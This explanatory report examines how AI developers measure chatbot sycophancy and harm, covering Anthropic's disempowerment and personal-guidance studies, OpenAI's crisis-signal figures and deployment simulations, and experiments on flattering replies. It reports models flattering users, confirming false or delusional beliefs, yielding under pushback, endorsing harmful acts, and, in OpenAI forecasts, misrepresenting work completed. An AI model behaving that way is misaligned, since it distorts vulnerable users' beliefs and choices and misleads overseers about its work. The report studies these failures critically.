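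Opus 4.5 also had to judge which beliefs were false without being able to check them. In one severe example from its instructions, a woman believes her husband is poisoning her, and Claude encourages her to leave immediately. If she is right, that is good advice, but the transcript looks the same either way. The instructions tell the model to use its best judgement of expert consensus, which helps with claims about vaccines or the moon landing but not with claims about a user's private life.

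Missed cases lower the reported rate, though the only source of them that the researchers measured has a small effect. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the Haiku screener discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three distortions. If it discarded the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion in the main sample, correcting for this would raise the rate from 0.076% to about 0.086%. Nobody has measured how many severe cases Opus overlooked.

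So 0.076% is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The true rate is very unlikely to be zero, because that would mean Claude fabricated whole groups of similar conversations about persecution and prophecy in the cluster summaries. But it could easily be half the published rate. Sharma and colleagues say their results should not be taken as high-precision estimates.

### Signs that a distortion took hold

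The study found visible signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). It found no actualized value judgement distortion. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at 0.045% to 0.052% and 0.016% to 0.021%, but they account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in labeling the conversations.

Reality distortion was recorded more than twice as often as action distortion, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because action distortion has stricter criteria. Reality distortion requires a user to hold a false belief and either say something that shows conviction, such as "you've opened my eyes", or report having acted on it. Action distortion requires a user to have acted because of Claude and to express regret or recognise that the act went against their own judgement. Someone who sends a cruel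 message that Claude wrote and feels fine about it isn't counted. Value judgement distortion requires the user to adopt a value from Claude and then disown it, which few people would do within one conversation.

Some users with actualized reality distortion had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most kept their distorted beliefs. Users in the action group, by contrast, had typically sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A chart in Anthropic's summary shows that signs of either kind were most common in conversations about society and culture (about 0.65%) and relationships (about 0.57%).

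Sharma and colleagues argue that the actualized rates are probably a lower bound, because users may act on a conversation and never return to report it. Someone who has absorbed a false belief doesn't know there is anything to report. If a user voiced regret in a new chat, the study could not connect it with the earlier advice. The instructions also told the model to answer "unknown" when the evidence was unclear.

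But a figure is a lower bound only if false positives don't outnumber missed cases, and the researchers had little evidence about false positives. They adjusted the prompts until Claude's output matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. For value judgements, they found no examples. They reason that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious hits when they scanned a larger set of conversations. This would catch a bad classifier, but a rate of 0.048% is so low that a fairly good classifier's mistakes could still account for much of it. For reality distortion, the model checked about 7,200 conversations. If it wrongly flagged signs of actualization in 5% of them, that would be 360 false alarms, half the number reported.

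Some of the true positives would not be harm that Claude caused. For example, the instructions count a user who already believes he is under surveillance and thanks Claude for confirming it, if he says that this has strengthened his conviction. He might have become just as certain without Claude. On balance, the rate is probably too low, because little of what follows a conversation appears in it. But that is a judgement about how people behave, and the validation data do not establish it.

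### Approval, and the rise during 2025

People who click thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude share the whole conversation with Anthropic, which keeps it longer than ordinary chats. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average, and this was true for all three distortions.

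The approval rate fell well below average where there were signs of actualized action or value judgement distortion. This is less informative than it sounds, because those two categories mostly require regret, and people who regret following Claude's advice are unlikely to praise it. It is more revealing that users with actualized reality distortion, who had adopted a false belief, still rated their conversations above average.

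Timing may explain part of the extra approval. Users gave a thumbs up in 73% to 76% of ratings at the end of 2024 and in about 83% from June 2025 onwards. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common after May 2025, but the study compares their approval rate with the average for the whole period, 79.8%. If they all dated from the later months, their rate would be about three points above that average even if users rated them the same as other conversations from those months. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

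Approval matters most if developers train on it. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such training might encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Developers use preference models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer, to steer training. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as a random pick, so it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The program grading the replies was noisy, which may have obscured a real difference.

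The same feedback data contain the study's only evidence about change over time. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actualized reality distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August and then fell somewhat. The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models are a plausible cause. However, it built up over several months, while a change in the model's behaviour should have shown up as soon as people switched.

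A shift in topics may also help explain the increase, since rated conversations about software became less common and those about mental health and relationships became more common. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

The users who give feedback may have changed too. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 ratings concern a troubling conversation and 400 are complaints about broken code, a better model that halves the complaints leaves only 800 ratings. The troubling share then rises from 5% to 6.25%, although the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor, and Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives suddenly became so much harder. They can't separate these explanations and suspect that several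 contributed.

Anthropic says that rates of sycophantic behaviour have declined with each generation of Claude. If so, the models were flattering people less while potentially disempowering conversations took up a growing share of the feedback. This is possible because a model that flatters less in any given exchange can still produce more bad conversations if people start bringing it harder problems.

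Feedback data can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Actualized reality distortion peaked at 1% in the feedback data, about twenty times the 0.048% found in general traffic that December. The four months between the two measurements may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably because people rate the conversations that stand out.

### Sycophancy when people ask what to do

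Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy itself in conversations where flattery could do some harm. It started with one million conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, in which someone asked what they should do in their own life, such as whether to take a job. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions.

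Another classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the conversations in which people asked it for guidance about a relationship. This is not the rate across all of Claude's replies or users. Relationships accounted for 12% of guidance conversations, so the 25% represents about 1,130 of the 639,000 people. Most other topics had much lower rates. In the sycophantic relationship conversations, Claude typically agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped someone find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness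 because they had asked it to.

The spirituality figure is harder to interpret because it is unclear what a frank answer would be when somebody asks, for example, what God wants them to do. A believer and an atheist might grade the same reply differently. A relationship question, such as whether a partner's texts are manipulative, is at least partly factual. Anthropic concentrated on relationships, which had the most sycophantic conversations in total.

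Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Anthropic thinks Claude gives way because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only the user's side of the story. That is plausible, but the rates would differ somewhat anyway, because one of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that one only when a user pushes back.

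Classifier errors affect this result less than the disempowerment study's, because the behaviour is much more common. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of the conversations in which Claude behaved well, those false alarms would account for about a third of the 9%. That would be a serious error, but most of the finding would remain. The same error rate among the conversations that Opus 4.5 read for the disempowerment study would produce about three times as many false alarms as there were severe cases of reality distortion.

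Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, on conversations that users had agreed to share. A deeper concern is that the grader is also Claude. If Claude models tend to mistake a certain kind of agreement for kindness, the grader will not flag it.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote artificial requests for relationship advice that copied how real users get Claude to give in, such as by criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for the model.

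Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and sycophancy also fell across guidance as a whole. The halving was measured in a stress test, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate in live use has fallen to 12.5%. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button, and gave the new model part of each as though it had written the earlier replies itself. Because Claude tries to stay consistent with its earlier replies, this setup makes sycophancy harder to avoid.

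A model that does better under these conditions probably does better in ordinary ones too, though not necessarily by the same amount. OpenAI's estimated improvement in production was smaller than the one on its hardest test cases. The stress test and the training also both drew on situations in which Claude was known to give way, so the test favours a model trained on such situations. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. To find out whether the 25% figure has changed, it would have to repeat the spring study on the newer model's traffic.

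### Why 9% and 0.076% do not conflict

One Anthropic study found sycophancy in about 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The other found a problem in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, of all conversations, including those about programming. In the guidance study, about 59 of every 1,000 conversations asked for guidance, and about five of those were sycophantic. That is about 0.5% of all conversations, before accounting for any difference in severity between the problems the two studies measured.

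The two studies also set very different thresholds. Telling someone that an expensive purchase is a great investment in themselves could count as sycophancy, while severe reality distortion would require something like confirming a delusion. Mild reality distortion, which the instructions describe partly as sycophancy, occurred in about 17 of every 1,000 conversations. This is higher than the guidance study's five per 1,000, as expected, because it includes flattery and unchallenged errors in conversations of every kind.

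The numbers are therefore compatible, but they can't be used to confirm each other, because the studies used different graders and largely different models, and covered different months. The guidance study also filtered for unique users. If people who talk to Claude every day about a failing marriage receive more flattery than occasional users, that filter lowers the measured rate per conversation, because it removes most of the heaviest users' conversations.

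Neither rate measures how many people were harmed. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Others told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A flattering answer could do more damage to someone with nobody else to ask, though without it that person might have had no advice at all.

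### Emotional conversations

A year earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 were "affective", meaning people came for emotional or psychological reasons, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Claude discourages romantic roleplay and its users must be adults, so these shares could be very different on apps built for companionship.

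Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. The remaining conversations were not necessarily sycophantic, because some requests give no reason for pushback. Someone who asks how to comfort a grieving friend, for example, has said nothing that needs correcting. To identify sycophancy, a grader has to judge when pushback was due, and this study did not include that judgment.

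Anthropic found that users sounded slightly more positive at the end of conversations than at the beginning. It had Claude rate how positive the user's first three and last three messages were on a five-point scale, in conversations with at least six user messages. The most common result was no change, increases outnumbered decreases, and large swings were uncommon. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

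The result is somewhat reassuring about despair, but it doesn't show that users weren't flattered, because flattery also cheers people up. A user who arrives worried about his job and leaves convinced that he is a prophet would score as being in a better mood. The scoring prompt tells the model to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed, and it gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive statement. Anthropic acknowledges that people also tend to open with a problem and move on to calmer discussion, whatever the chatbot says. The study left out delusions and conspiracy theories, where the disempowerment study later found its most serious cases.

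### Public chat logs

All of these rates come from one company's product, and the company's own models did the grading. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ for other chatbots, because the models behave differently and attract different people. They published their prompts so that others can make the comparison. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has far more users, has reported only relative changes in sycophancy in live traffic.

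Outsiders can study ChatGPT use through conversations that are already public. The best-known collections are WildChat and a set of 47,000 shared chats that the Washington Post analysed. Anyone can read these conversations and check whether a label is right, which is a great advantage over the company studies. However, the collections are not random samples of everything people type into ChatGPT.

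A different mix of topics, such as WildChat's greater share of casual and creative use, can change a rate considerably. Suppose a chatbot misleads people in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of all others. The overall rate will be 2.4% in a public log where relationships make up a fifth of the conversations, but 1.35% in real traffic if they make up only a twentieth.

Researchers could correct for that by weighting the rate for each topic by that topic's share of real traffic, if a developer had published those shares. The correction assumes that public conversations about relationships resemble private ones. They may not in the Washington Post's set, which contains only conversations that users chose to share. People share chats that are useful, funny or alarming, so ridiculous flattery is more likely to be shared than a sensible answer, which would raise the measured rate.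 Someone in the middle of a delusion may share many chats to spread the revelation, or none for fear of being watched. Shame would keep out other conversations, such as those in which a person asked for help with a message and later regretted sending it.

Some of these biases raise the measured rate and others lower it, by unknown amounts, so a sycophancy rate from public logs can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 9%. The logs that people donate after a chatbot has harmed them are even more selective. Public conversations are better suited to checking the classifiers. Several people could label a few thousand WildChat conversations using the published disempowerment criteria, then count how often Claude wrongly classified one as severe. This would not give the exact false-alarm rate for Claude's own traffic, because people talk about different things there. But it would test far more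 than 50 conversations without opening anyone's private chats.

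## What developers disclose about users in crisis

Anthropic's rates are mostly shares of conversations. OpenAI can also count users, and on 27 October 2025 it estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible crisis signals in a given week. It called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that conversations with these signals are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
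|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | not published |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | not published | unknown | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Suicide has two rows because OpenAI defined it more narrowly for users than for messages. If someone writes that everyone would be better off without him, his message may count toward the 0.05% of messages, but he would probably not count toward the 0.15% of users unless he also mentioned a plan or an intention. Users who only hint at suicide would be in addition to the 1.2 million, and their number is unknown.

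OpenAI published only the percentages. Its chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* both used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people. The three groups add up to nearly 3 million, but this counts some people more than once, because OpenAI says some users show more than one type of risk. If the overlap were as large as possible, the total would be 1.2 million.

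ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to about 1.2 billion by September. At the old rates, 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with explicit suicidal signs. But those rates are for people who used ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and newer users may differ in age, country and what they want from a chatbot. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites an OpenAI finding that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. If the 400 million additional users showed signs of psychosis or mania half as often as the first 800 million, the total with those signs would be 700,000 instead of 840,000.

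The product has changed too. People may write fewer affectionate messages to a model that stops encouraging them, which would lower the attachment rate even if the users stayed the same. OpenAI's February update announced new tests and a feature for alerting a trusted contact, but it gave no new figures for the share of users in crisis.

### False alarms and shifting definitions

OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives from its system to catch a useful share of the true cases. It did not publish the system's precision or recall, so outsiders can't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to its figures.

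False alarms can distort the share of users flagged more than the share of messages. OpenAI reported signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users in a given week. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. These errors would make up a tenth of the flagged messages. But they would almost always fall on different people, so about 0.02% of users would receive a false flag each week, more than a quarter of the reported share. Correct flags add fewer users per message because someone in a manic episode is likely to send several such messages and still counts as one user.

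The classifier will also miss people. A woman who is planning suicide might ask ChatGPT only how to write a will and find a home for her dog. Neither request is an explicit sign of suicidal intent, and a classifier that treated such requests as signs would flag many people who are just getting organised.

The categories OpenAI measures can change. It bases them on what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. The mental health guide covers isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania, but the published 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. If OpenAI later counted isolated delusions too, the rate would rise even if users' health had not changed. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines the guides and its methods, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable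 with the current ones.

### Comparison with the general population

One way to judge these rates is to ask whether they are higher than expected among 800 million people. According to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but most of the difference could be because the first figure covers a year and OpenAI's covers a week.

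If each of those young Americans had suicidal thoughts during only one week of the year, and the weeks were evenly spread, about 0.24% would have them in any given week. If the thoughts lasted ten weeks, 2.4% would. Similarly, if 0.15% of users show signs each week, the share who show them over a year could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%, depending on whether they are the same people or different people each week.

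Even if both rates were weekly, they would measure different things. Surveys cover suicidal thoughts, including those people have told nobody about, while OpenAI counts only people who expressed possible planning or intent to ChatGPT, which is more serious. Young Americans also don't represent ChatGPT's users worldwide well. So although 0.15% is below even the lowest of these estimates, it doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are less suicidal than other people.

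Psychosis is harder to compare because no survey measures how many people "show possible signs" of it in a week. An anonymous commenter in a forum thread, *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs*, cited a US National Institutes of Health figure that 2.8% of American adults had bipolar disorder in the past year, and argued that OpenAI's rates were not notably high. Bipolar disorder and psychosis are different conditions, as was acknowledged in the thread, and people with bipolar disorder spend much of the year neither manic nor psychotic. If they were manic for an average of three weeks a year, about 0.16% of adults would be manic in any week, which is higher than OpenAI's 0.07% but of the same order of magnitude. Because the three weeks is an assumption, the calculation shows only that OpenAI's rate is unsurprising.

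Lifetime rates are higher again, because they include people whose only episode was decades ago. Some figures measure susceptibility instead of episodes. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They said those most vulnerable to constant validation included people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Altman had spoken of serious problems for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. These claims can both be true. Perhaps one user in ten is susceptible, and far fewer are in trouble in any particular week. So the 0.07% can't be used to estimate how many people a flattering chatbot puts at risk.

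ChatGPT could be harming users even if their rates of these conditions exactly matched those of the general population. Platformer considers the more important question to be how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions. If ChatGPT had pushed 50,000 of the 560,000 people into psychosis or mania, the rate without it would have been 0.064% of users instead of 0.07%, and no population survey is precise enough to detect that difference. ChatGPT may also have persuaded some of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs to call a helpline. OpenAI's percentages include distressed people whether ChatGPT helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

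### How ChatGPT replied

OpenAI published evidence about ChatGPT's replies, but almost all of it compares one model with another. Its October announcement reported three kinds of result for a GPT-5 update released on 3 October. The first two compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the third compares it with the older GPT-4o.

| | Acceptable replies on hard tests | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, judged by clinicians |
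|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI reported only relative reductions in bad replies in live use, not the absolute rates behind them. If ChatGPT had been replying badly to 10% of the 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, a 65% cut would still leave about 20,000 people getting a bad reply each week, compared with about 2,000 if the starting rate had been 1%.

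An undesired reply isn't necessarily harmful. OpenAI counts replies that "do not fully comply" with its guides, which could include a kind and sensible answer that leaves out a helpline number. The 65% figure could therefore overstate or understate the reduction in harmful replies, depending on which failures the update fixed.

The 92% and 91% come from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This exaggerates both the failure rate and the improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of ordinary cases, but in different ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, although the two are equally safe.

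The measured improvement depends on the test, even when the subject and the models are the same. On the suicide and self-harm test in OpenAI's announcement, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. On the addendum's two tests, it fell by 47% for users who intend to harm themselves and by 44% for requests for instructions.

OpenAI also says that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in difficult long conversations, but it does not define what counts as one success. If 95% of conversations contained no failure, that would be a good result for a hard test. If the figure instead refers to single replies, and failures are independent, about 64% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

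For the third kind of result, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Two people who each labelled half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians did considerably better than chance. Still, another clinician would have accepted some of the replies labelled "undesired". OpenAI gave no figure for how often clinicians agree on whether a user is showing signs of psychosis, which is a separate judgement.

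Critics have noticed that the announcement presents the company favorably. Raicu quotes an earlier warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. She points to the announcement's subtitle, which advertises the 65% to 80% reductions. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that Adler also responded to the disclosure in a New York Times essay, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough.

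If OpenAI cared only about its image, it probably would not have published percentages that imply more than a million suicidal users a week. But the selection Adler describes fits the rest of the announcement. OpenAI gave absolute rates for its users' distress, which it can attribute to causes outside its product, but only relative improvements for its product's mistakes.

### An absolute rate for bad replies

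By July 2026 OpenAI was also publishing absolute rates for bad replies. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next family of models, estimates that 0.03% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns contain a disallowed reply about mental health, compared with 0.02% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI puts the reduction at roughly 40%, based on the unrounded rates.

OpenAI forecasts the rates using a method it calls deployment simulation. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removes the final reply, and has the new model write another one. Software then checks whether the new reply breaks OpenAI's rules. The sample includes only text-only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

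Simulating deployment predicts everyday behaviour much better than testing with a set of hard prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, examined kinds of misbehaviour whose live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in its study of GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a baseline built from challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

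Hard tests can also exaggerate the size of a change even when they show its direction correctly. In OpenAI's newest mental health test, a simulated user continues a difficult conversation and adapts to the model's answers. GPT-5.5 failed 18% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.9%, a fall of 95%, compared with roughly 40% in the forecast. The older GPT-5.4 had failed only 1.5% of the time, so newer models are not always safer. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14.4% of the time, slightly more than GPT-5.5 at 13.2%.

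The forecast's simulation keeps the old model's earlier replies in each conversation, so it can't show when the new model would have led a conversation astray from the start. It also stops at the new reply, before the user can respond. This probably matters little for a single dangerous answer but more for a delusional spiral, which develops over many exchanges.

The absolute rate is also so low that classifier errors could account for all of it. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 5,000 would produce a rate of 0.02% even if the model never broke the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Comparing two models under the same labels is safer, but OpenAI didn't adjust for testing several categories. It called a change significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, so if ten categories had not changed, one would still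 be expected to pass. Only mental health and sexual content passed, and sexual content rose by 40%.

These estimates can depend heavily on the method. OpenAI's previous report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), estimated that 56 in 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would break the company's rule on harassment. In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the fall probably comes from changes to the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models on harassment in the July report. OpenAI says these changes were large enough to make the two reports' estimates incomparable.

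The mental health rates can't be divided by the October figures either to get the share of people in crisis whom ChatGPT answered badly. In October, 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the 0.03% for GPT-5.5 referred to the same situations, ChatGPT would have given three bad replies for every message that showed such signs. The categories must differ, partly because OpenAI's mental health rule also covers isolated delusions. The samples and dates differ too, and false alarms may add to either rate.

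Both rates are for the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards. OpenAI said in April that it expected fewer violations in the real product, where other systems can intervene. The rates may also differ in spoken conversations. OpenAI reports that its GPT-Live-1 voice model gave acceptable replies on mental health 84% of the time in a test that used synthetic prompts converted to speech, up from 57% for the earlier voice mode. The company says these figures do not show how the model performs across all live traffic.

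In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from live use and human testers. This is another comparison on difficult cases, and the deployment paper found that such comparisons predict changes in live rates poorly.

### Sycophancy in live traffic

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that sycophancy in live use had fallen by 69% and 75% with GPT-5, based on a random sample of ChatGPT's replies. A random sample fairly measures ordinary replies, but flattery of someone during a manic episode would have almost no effect on the result. Sycophancy could therefore fall by 69% overall without falling at all for the people most likely to be hurt.

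OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly by scoring its replies for sycophancy and rewarding low scores. If it used a similar grader to measure the result, part of the measured improvement may be flattery that the grader misses. The company doesn't say whether the two graders were related. People who had no part in the training could check by rating a sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

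According to the same report, on prompts representative of live ChatGPT use, the share of replies with a major factual error was 44% lower in relative terms for the main GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o. Human checkers agreed with the grading program on 75% of the claims they examined. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the program tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible because the program had access to the web, but OpenAI was evaluating its own grader.

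The 2026 forecasts also cover deception. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often. When the company used the simulation to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates for such behaviours, the results were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The predicted 10% change is small compared with that error, although comparing two simulated models should cancel out some of the error.

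### OpenAI's figures beside Anthropic's

Both companies have now published absolute rates, but they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophantic replies | Sampled ChatGPT replies | Relative falls of 69% and 75% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users with possible crisis signals | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.07% to 0.15% per category |
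| OpenAI, July 2026 | Disallowed replies on mental health | Simulated ChatGPT turns | 0.02% and 0.03% |
| Anthropic, traffic from December 2025 | Severe vulnerability | Claude conversations | About 0.33% |
| Anthropic, traffic from December 2025 | Severe reality distortion potential | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Anthropic, traffic from spring 2026 | Sycophantic behaviour | Claude conversations seeking personal guidance | 9% |

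OpenAI's 0.15% counts users and Anthropic's 0.33% counts conversations, so the higher figure does not mean that Claude's users are more troubled than ChatGPT's. Someone in crisis who starts ten conversations in a week counts once in OpenAI's figure but could count ten times in Anthropic's. Anthropic's vulnerability scale also covers more than suicide, psychosis or mania.

The rates for bad replies are no easier to compare, because OpenAI's 0.02% is a share of replies and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations. Assuming ten replies per conversation, OpenAI's rate would equal 0.2% of conversations if no conversation had more than one disallowed reply, which is higher than Anthropic's rate. If the disallowed replies came ten to a conversation, it would equal 0.02%, which is lower. The companies also use different criteria. OpenAI assesses whether a reply broke its rules, while Anthropic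 assesses how badly a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality.

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about its method, because it published its prompts while OpenAI only described its categories. Google DeepMind's manipulation study, by Akbulut and colleagues, used recruited participants, so it can't give a rate for people who use Gemini of their own accord.

None of the rates in the table measures how many people in crisis got a bad answer. OpenAI could probably estimate this, because it already links flagged messages to weekly users and has software that labels replies. It would need to apply both to the same conversations, have clinicians check a sample, and publish the result as a share of users. That would replace the guess of 1% or 10% with a measurement, though it would not show whether the bad answers made anyone worse.

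## What flattering answers do to beliefs and conduct in experiments

Experiments can show how flattering replies affect people, which even a perfect count of bad replies would not. Researchers randomly assign participants to a flattering chatbot or a different one. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large for chance can be attributed to the chatbots.

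In the best-known work of this kind, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 language models with human advisers, then tested flattering replies on 2,405 people. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

### Eleven models against human advice

The audit counted how often each model endorsed something the user had done or was planning. It used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole (where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly), and 6,560 sentences that mention potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when some documents were mailed.

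The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, where the 49% is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the *Science* paper puts the models 48% higher. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the models' own rates, which average about 87%. That is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high, whereas a 48% relative increase would have brought the models only to 58%. According to Stanford University's announcement (2026), the 49% covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts together, where the gaps were 48 and 51 points.

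When the models had to give one-word verdicts on the Reddit posts, they said the user was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the user, so a different group of people would also have scored above zero. Even so, the models agreed with the forum no more often than random guessing would. When they could answer at length, they endorsed the user slightly more often, in 56% of cases.

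On average, the models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. There was no human comparison.

The 87% and 47% figures count only replies that openly took a side. GPT-4o labelled each reply, and human checkers could reliably tell explicit endorsement from explicit objection, but not tacit endorsement from neutrality. The researchers therefore excluded all other replies, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests and 64% to 92% of its replies about harmful acts.

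With the excluded replies added back from the preprint's tables, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of all their replies to advice requests, compared with 12% for people, and explicitly objected in about 3%, compared with 19% for people. The models therefore differed from people at least as much in how rarely they objected as in how often they endorsed. Including the excluded replies also lowers the rate of explicit endorsement for harmful acts from 47% to about 10%. Cheng and colleagues report that nearly all the models still endorsed users more than people did under other ways of counting.

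The human advice came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be. The audit tested models from 2024 and 2025 and, like other offline tests, does not give a rate for everyday use.

### Feeling in the right

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. Reddit users had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o's answer had supported the poster. Participants read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The second rating combined their willingness to apologise, to do something to improve the situation, and to change some aspect of their own behaviour.

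In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in a live chat of eight exchanges. One version of the chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

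| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
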